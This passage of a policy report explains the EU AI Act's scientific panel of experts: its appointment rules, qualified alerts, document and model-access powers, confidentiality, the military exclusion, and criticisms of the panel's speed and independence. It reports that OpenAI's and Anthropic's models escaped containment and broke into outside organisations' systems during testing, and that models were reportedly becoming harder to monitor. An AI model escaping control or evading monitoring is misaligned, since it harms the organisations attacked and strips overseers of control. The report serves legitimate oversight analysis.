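A law could combine the two by requiring the largest AI developers to admit qualified evaluators, forbidding developers to end the access without good cause, and protecting the evaluators' right to publish their conclusions. A public body could choose the evaluators and settle disputes over redactions. Staff might speak less openly to evaluators required by law than to invited ones, and companies would send more of their answers through lawyers. Bank examiners face the same problem, which is one reason the law lets them inspect banks' files directly.

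## The European Union's panel of independent AI experts

Evaluators get access to Anthropic and OpenAI by contract, but the European Union can fine a company for keeping inspectors away from its model. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to companies that sell AI in Europe, wherever they are based. It has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces those rules.

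Article 68 of the EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel can formally warn the Office about a model, but only the Commission can demand documents, order tests or take the model off the European market.

### How the Commission chooses members

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out how the panel works. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts after a public call for applications, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three nationals on the panel, if qualified people apply and the panel still covers the subjects it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

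The call closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced 60 members on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most work in universities. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists nationals of all 27 EU countries and 11 people from outside the quota area, including the Canadian deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, two Americans and one Chinese citizen. The US government could not have cleared a group with this mix of nationalities through its usual process.

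Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, feared that national quotas would produce a weak panel. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025), he doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have a suitable expert. He wanted people who had tested frontier models themselves, including younger researchers. The Commission appointed several such people, though the quotas may still have kept out stronger candidates.

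Members serve in a personal capacity. During their term they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including any relevant interests of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

The panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR. Both organisations are now assessing OpenAI. The regulation refers to an expert's own contracts, so it is unclear whether it covers an agreement signed by an employer. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns work, and could keep such members off any task involving OpenAI. Zenner thought industry ties were acceptable if enough members had none and the group as a whole was impartial.

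The Commission can dismiss members who break the independence or confidentiality rules. The regulation does not list unwelcome advice as a ground for dismissal, so members have more formal protection than the American privacy board had. But the Commission can decline to renew a critic's term after two years.

### From a member's concern to a qualified alert

Article 90 lets the panel, but not a member acting alone, send the AI Office a formal warning called a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the test for systemic risk in Article 51. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. Developers of systemic-risk models have extra duties under Article 55, including assessing risks, reporting serious incidents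 and protecting the models from theft.

Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. The alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, according to Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu. More than half the members must then vote for it, which means at least 31 on a full panel.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information, the alert is not complete until that information arrives. If the office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. A lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two other panel members then advise the Commission on what to do. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

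The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert, even though the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for documents. Recital 163, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*). But Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, and a recital cannot turn that into a duty.

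### Documents, model access and outside evaluators

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that the Act requires companies to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The panel can ask the Commission to make a demand on its behalf. At least a third of the members, 20 on a full panel, must authorise the rapporteur to make the request. The rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do its task without the information and is not asking for more than it needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, and regularly reports its decisions to the AI Board.

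Only a rapporteur can make such a request, and the Commission's side appoints the rapporteurs. Members preparing an alert that the Commission did not ask for may therefore need its cooperation to get any evidence. If three members ask, the chair can also request a hearing with outside groups, which does not depend on company files. The Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded.

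Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert, or to judge whether a company has complied when documents are not enough. The Commission can demand access through an API (an interface for sending queries to a model) or other technical means, "including source code", so the evaluation could go beyond black-box testing.

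Article 92(2) lets the Commission appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation. An outside expert could therefore test a frontier model against its developer's wishes, which METR cannot do at Anthropic. The experts must meet the same standards of expertise and independence as panel members. If an evaluation might compromise a member's other work for the panel, the Commission must give that other work to someone else.

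If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

Amendments passed in July 2026 also gave the AI Office powers closer to those of a bank examiner. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Office's officials enter business premises, copy records and question staff when they investigate certain AI systems, including many, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own general-purpose models. However, the powers cover only premises in the EU, and most frontier developers do their main research in the United States.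 The powers also belong to officials, so panel members cannot inspect premises on their own authority.

### Trade secrets and publication

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. When the Commission obtains documents for the panel, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see them, through a secure system and for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and must describe how the three will keep it safe. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk. Every panel member signs a confidentiality declaration and remains bound by the EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy after leaving.

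This protects companies well, but it means up to 57 members may have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence behind it. They would depend on three colleagues, much as the public depended on the Skipjack reviewers.

The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's research service run jointly, must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations. It can leave out material that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is worryingly vague, and could cover findings that reflect badly on European policy without exposing any company's secrets. The regulation also doesn't give members an explicit right to announce that the secretariat withheld something. METR can do this when Anthropic redacts its reports.

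### Military and civilian uses of the same model

The panel cannot help with the most secret government AI. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as public agencies, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. The EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, so an outside expert worried about a French targeting system would have to rely on French institutions.

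Frontier models are harder to classify because companies may sell the same one to the public and to armed forces. According to Recital 24, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes falls under the Act, and the company must comply. A defence ministry's military use of that system remains outside the Act, as does its military use of a civilian product it has modified. But if the police later adopt a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

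Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model to European businesses and to a defence ministry. The panel could issue an alert about the model's ability to attack computer networks, and the Commission could test it. Neither could investigate how the ministry used it to choose targets, or inspect a system the company had adapted for the ministry alone. The exclusion refers to AI systems rather than the general-purpose models they are built on, so a company probably could not escape the rules for its model just by adding a military customer. Tests of the civilian version could also reveal faults the military version shares, though the panel could not confirm them there.

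### The panel's first six months

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The July amendments did not postpone this power, but they delayed most rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay therefore hardly affects the panel's main work.

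The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models that had escaped their developers' control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing that summer. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every containment breach, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

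This is good evidence of influence, although the Commission has not published the members' questions or the companies' answers. At its first in-person meeting, on November 23, the panel was still deciding the scope of its early work on subjects including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. No qualified alert had become public by early December, but the panel could have sent one privately, because the regulation does not expressly require the Commission to publish alerts.

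The incidents also raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development as well as from sale and use. The Commission could argue that a model attacking real companies is no longer in a laboratory test, while a developer could reply that it had never put that version on the market. If the developer is right, the panel's strongest powers would begin too late to address some of the most serious failures.

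### Is the panel too slow and too dependent?

Panel members have other jobs, and the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests. A member who spends weeks preparing an alert on their own initiative is not paid for that work. According to the regulation's preamble, the arrangement is a flexible way to bring in specialists when their knowledge is needed. It also lets people join without giving up university posts, which makes them less dependent on the Commission for income. Paying members for alerts that the panel adopts would keep these advantages and remove the financial penalty for taking the initiative.

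The panel's dependence on the Commission is harder to defend. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, assigns most of the work and helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, which protects their conclusions, but the Commission still strongly influences which questions they have the time and evidence to answer.

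The process can also be too slow. Members may need two weeks for a decision on documents, more time for the company to reply and for the panel to vote, and another two weeks for a decision on the alert. A developer could release a new model in the meantime. The reason given in the preamble for requiring a majority vote is that an alert can have serious consequences for a company. That is a reasonable argument for a vote before the Commission restricts a model, but a weaker one when the AI Office only has to look into a concern. A smaller group of members could be allowed to send an urgent warning, with the full panel voting later.

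Even a fast alert would achieve little if the AI Office lacked the staff to investigate it. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that there was criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, civil society groups, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others argued in an open letter that the most demanding rules still rely on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to use its full powers if the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were not enough.

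EU officials insist that the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). These penalties depend on the Commission finding violations. The July amendments require the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process, so they do not guarantee any particular number of staff.

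The Commission could fix some of the panel's weaknesses without changing the Act. With the member states' approval, it could amend its 2025 regulation to pay for alerts, let members appoint a rapporteur themselves, and require the AI Office to give reasons whenever it closes an alert.
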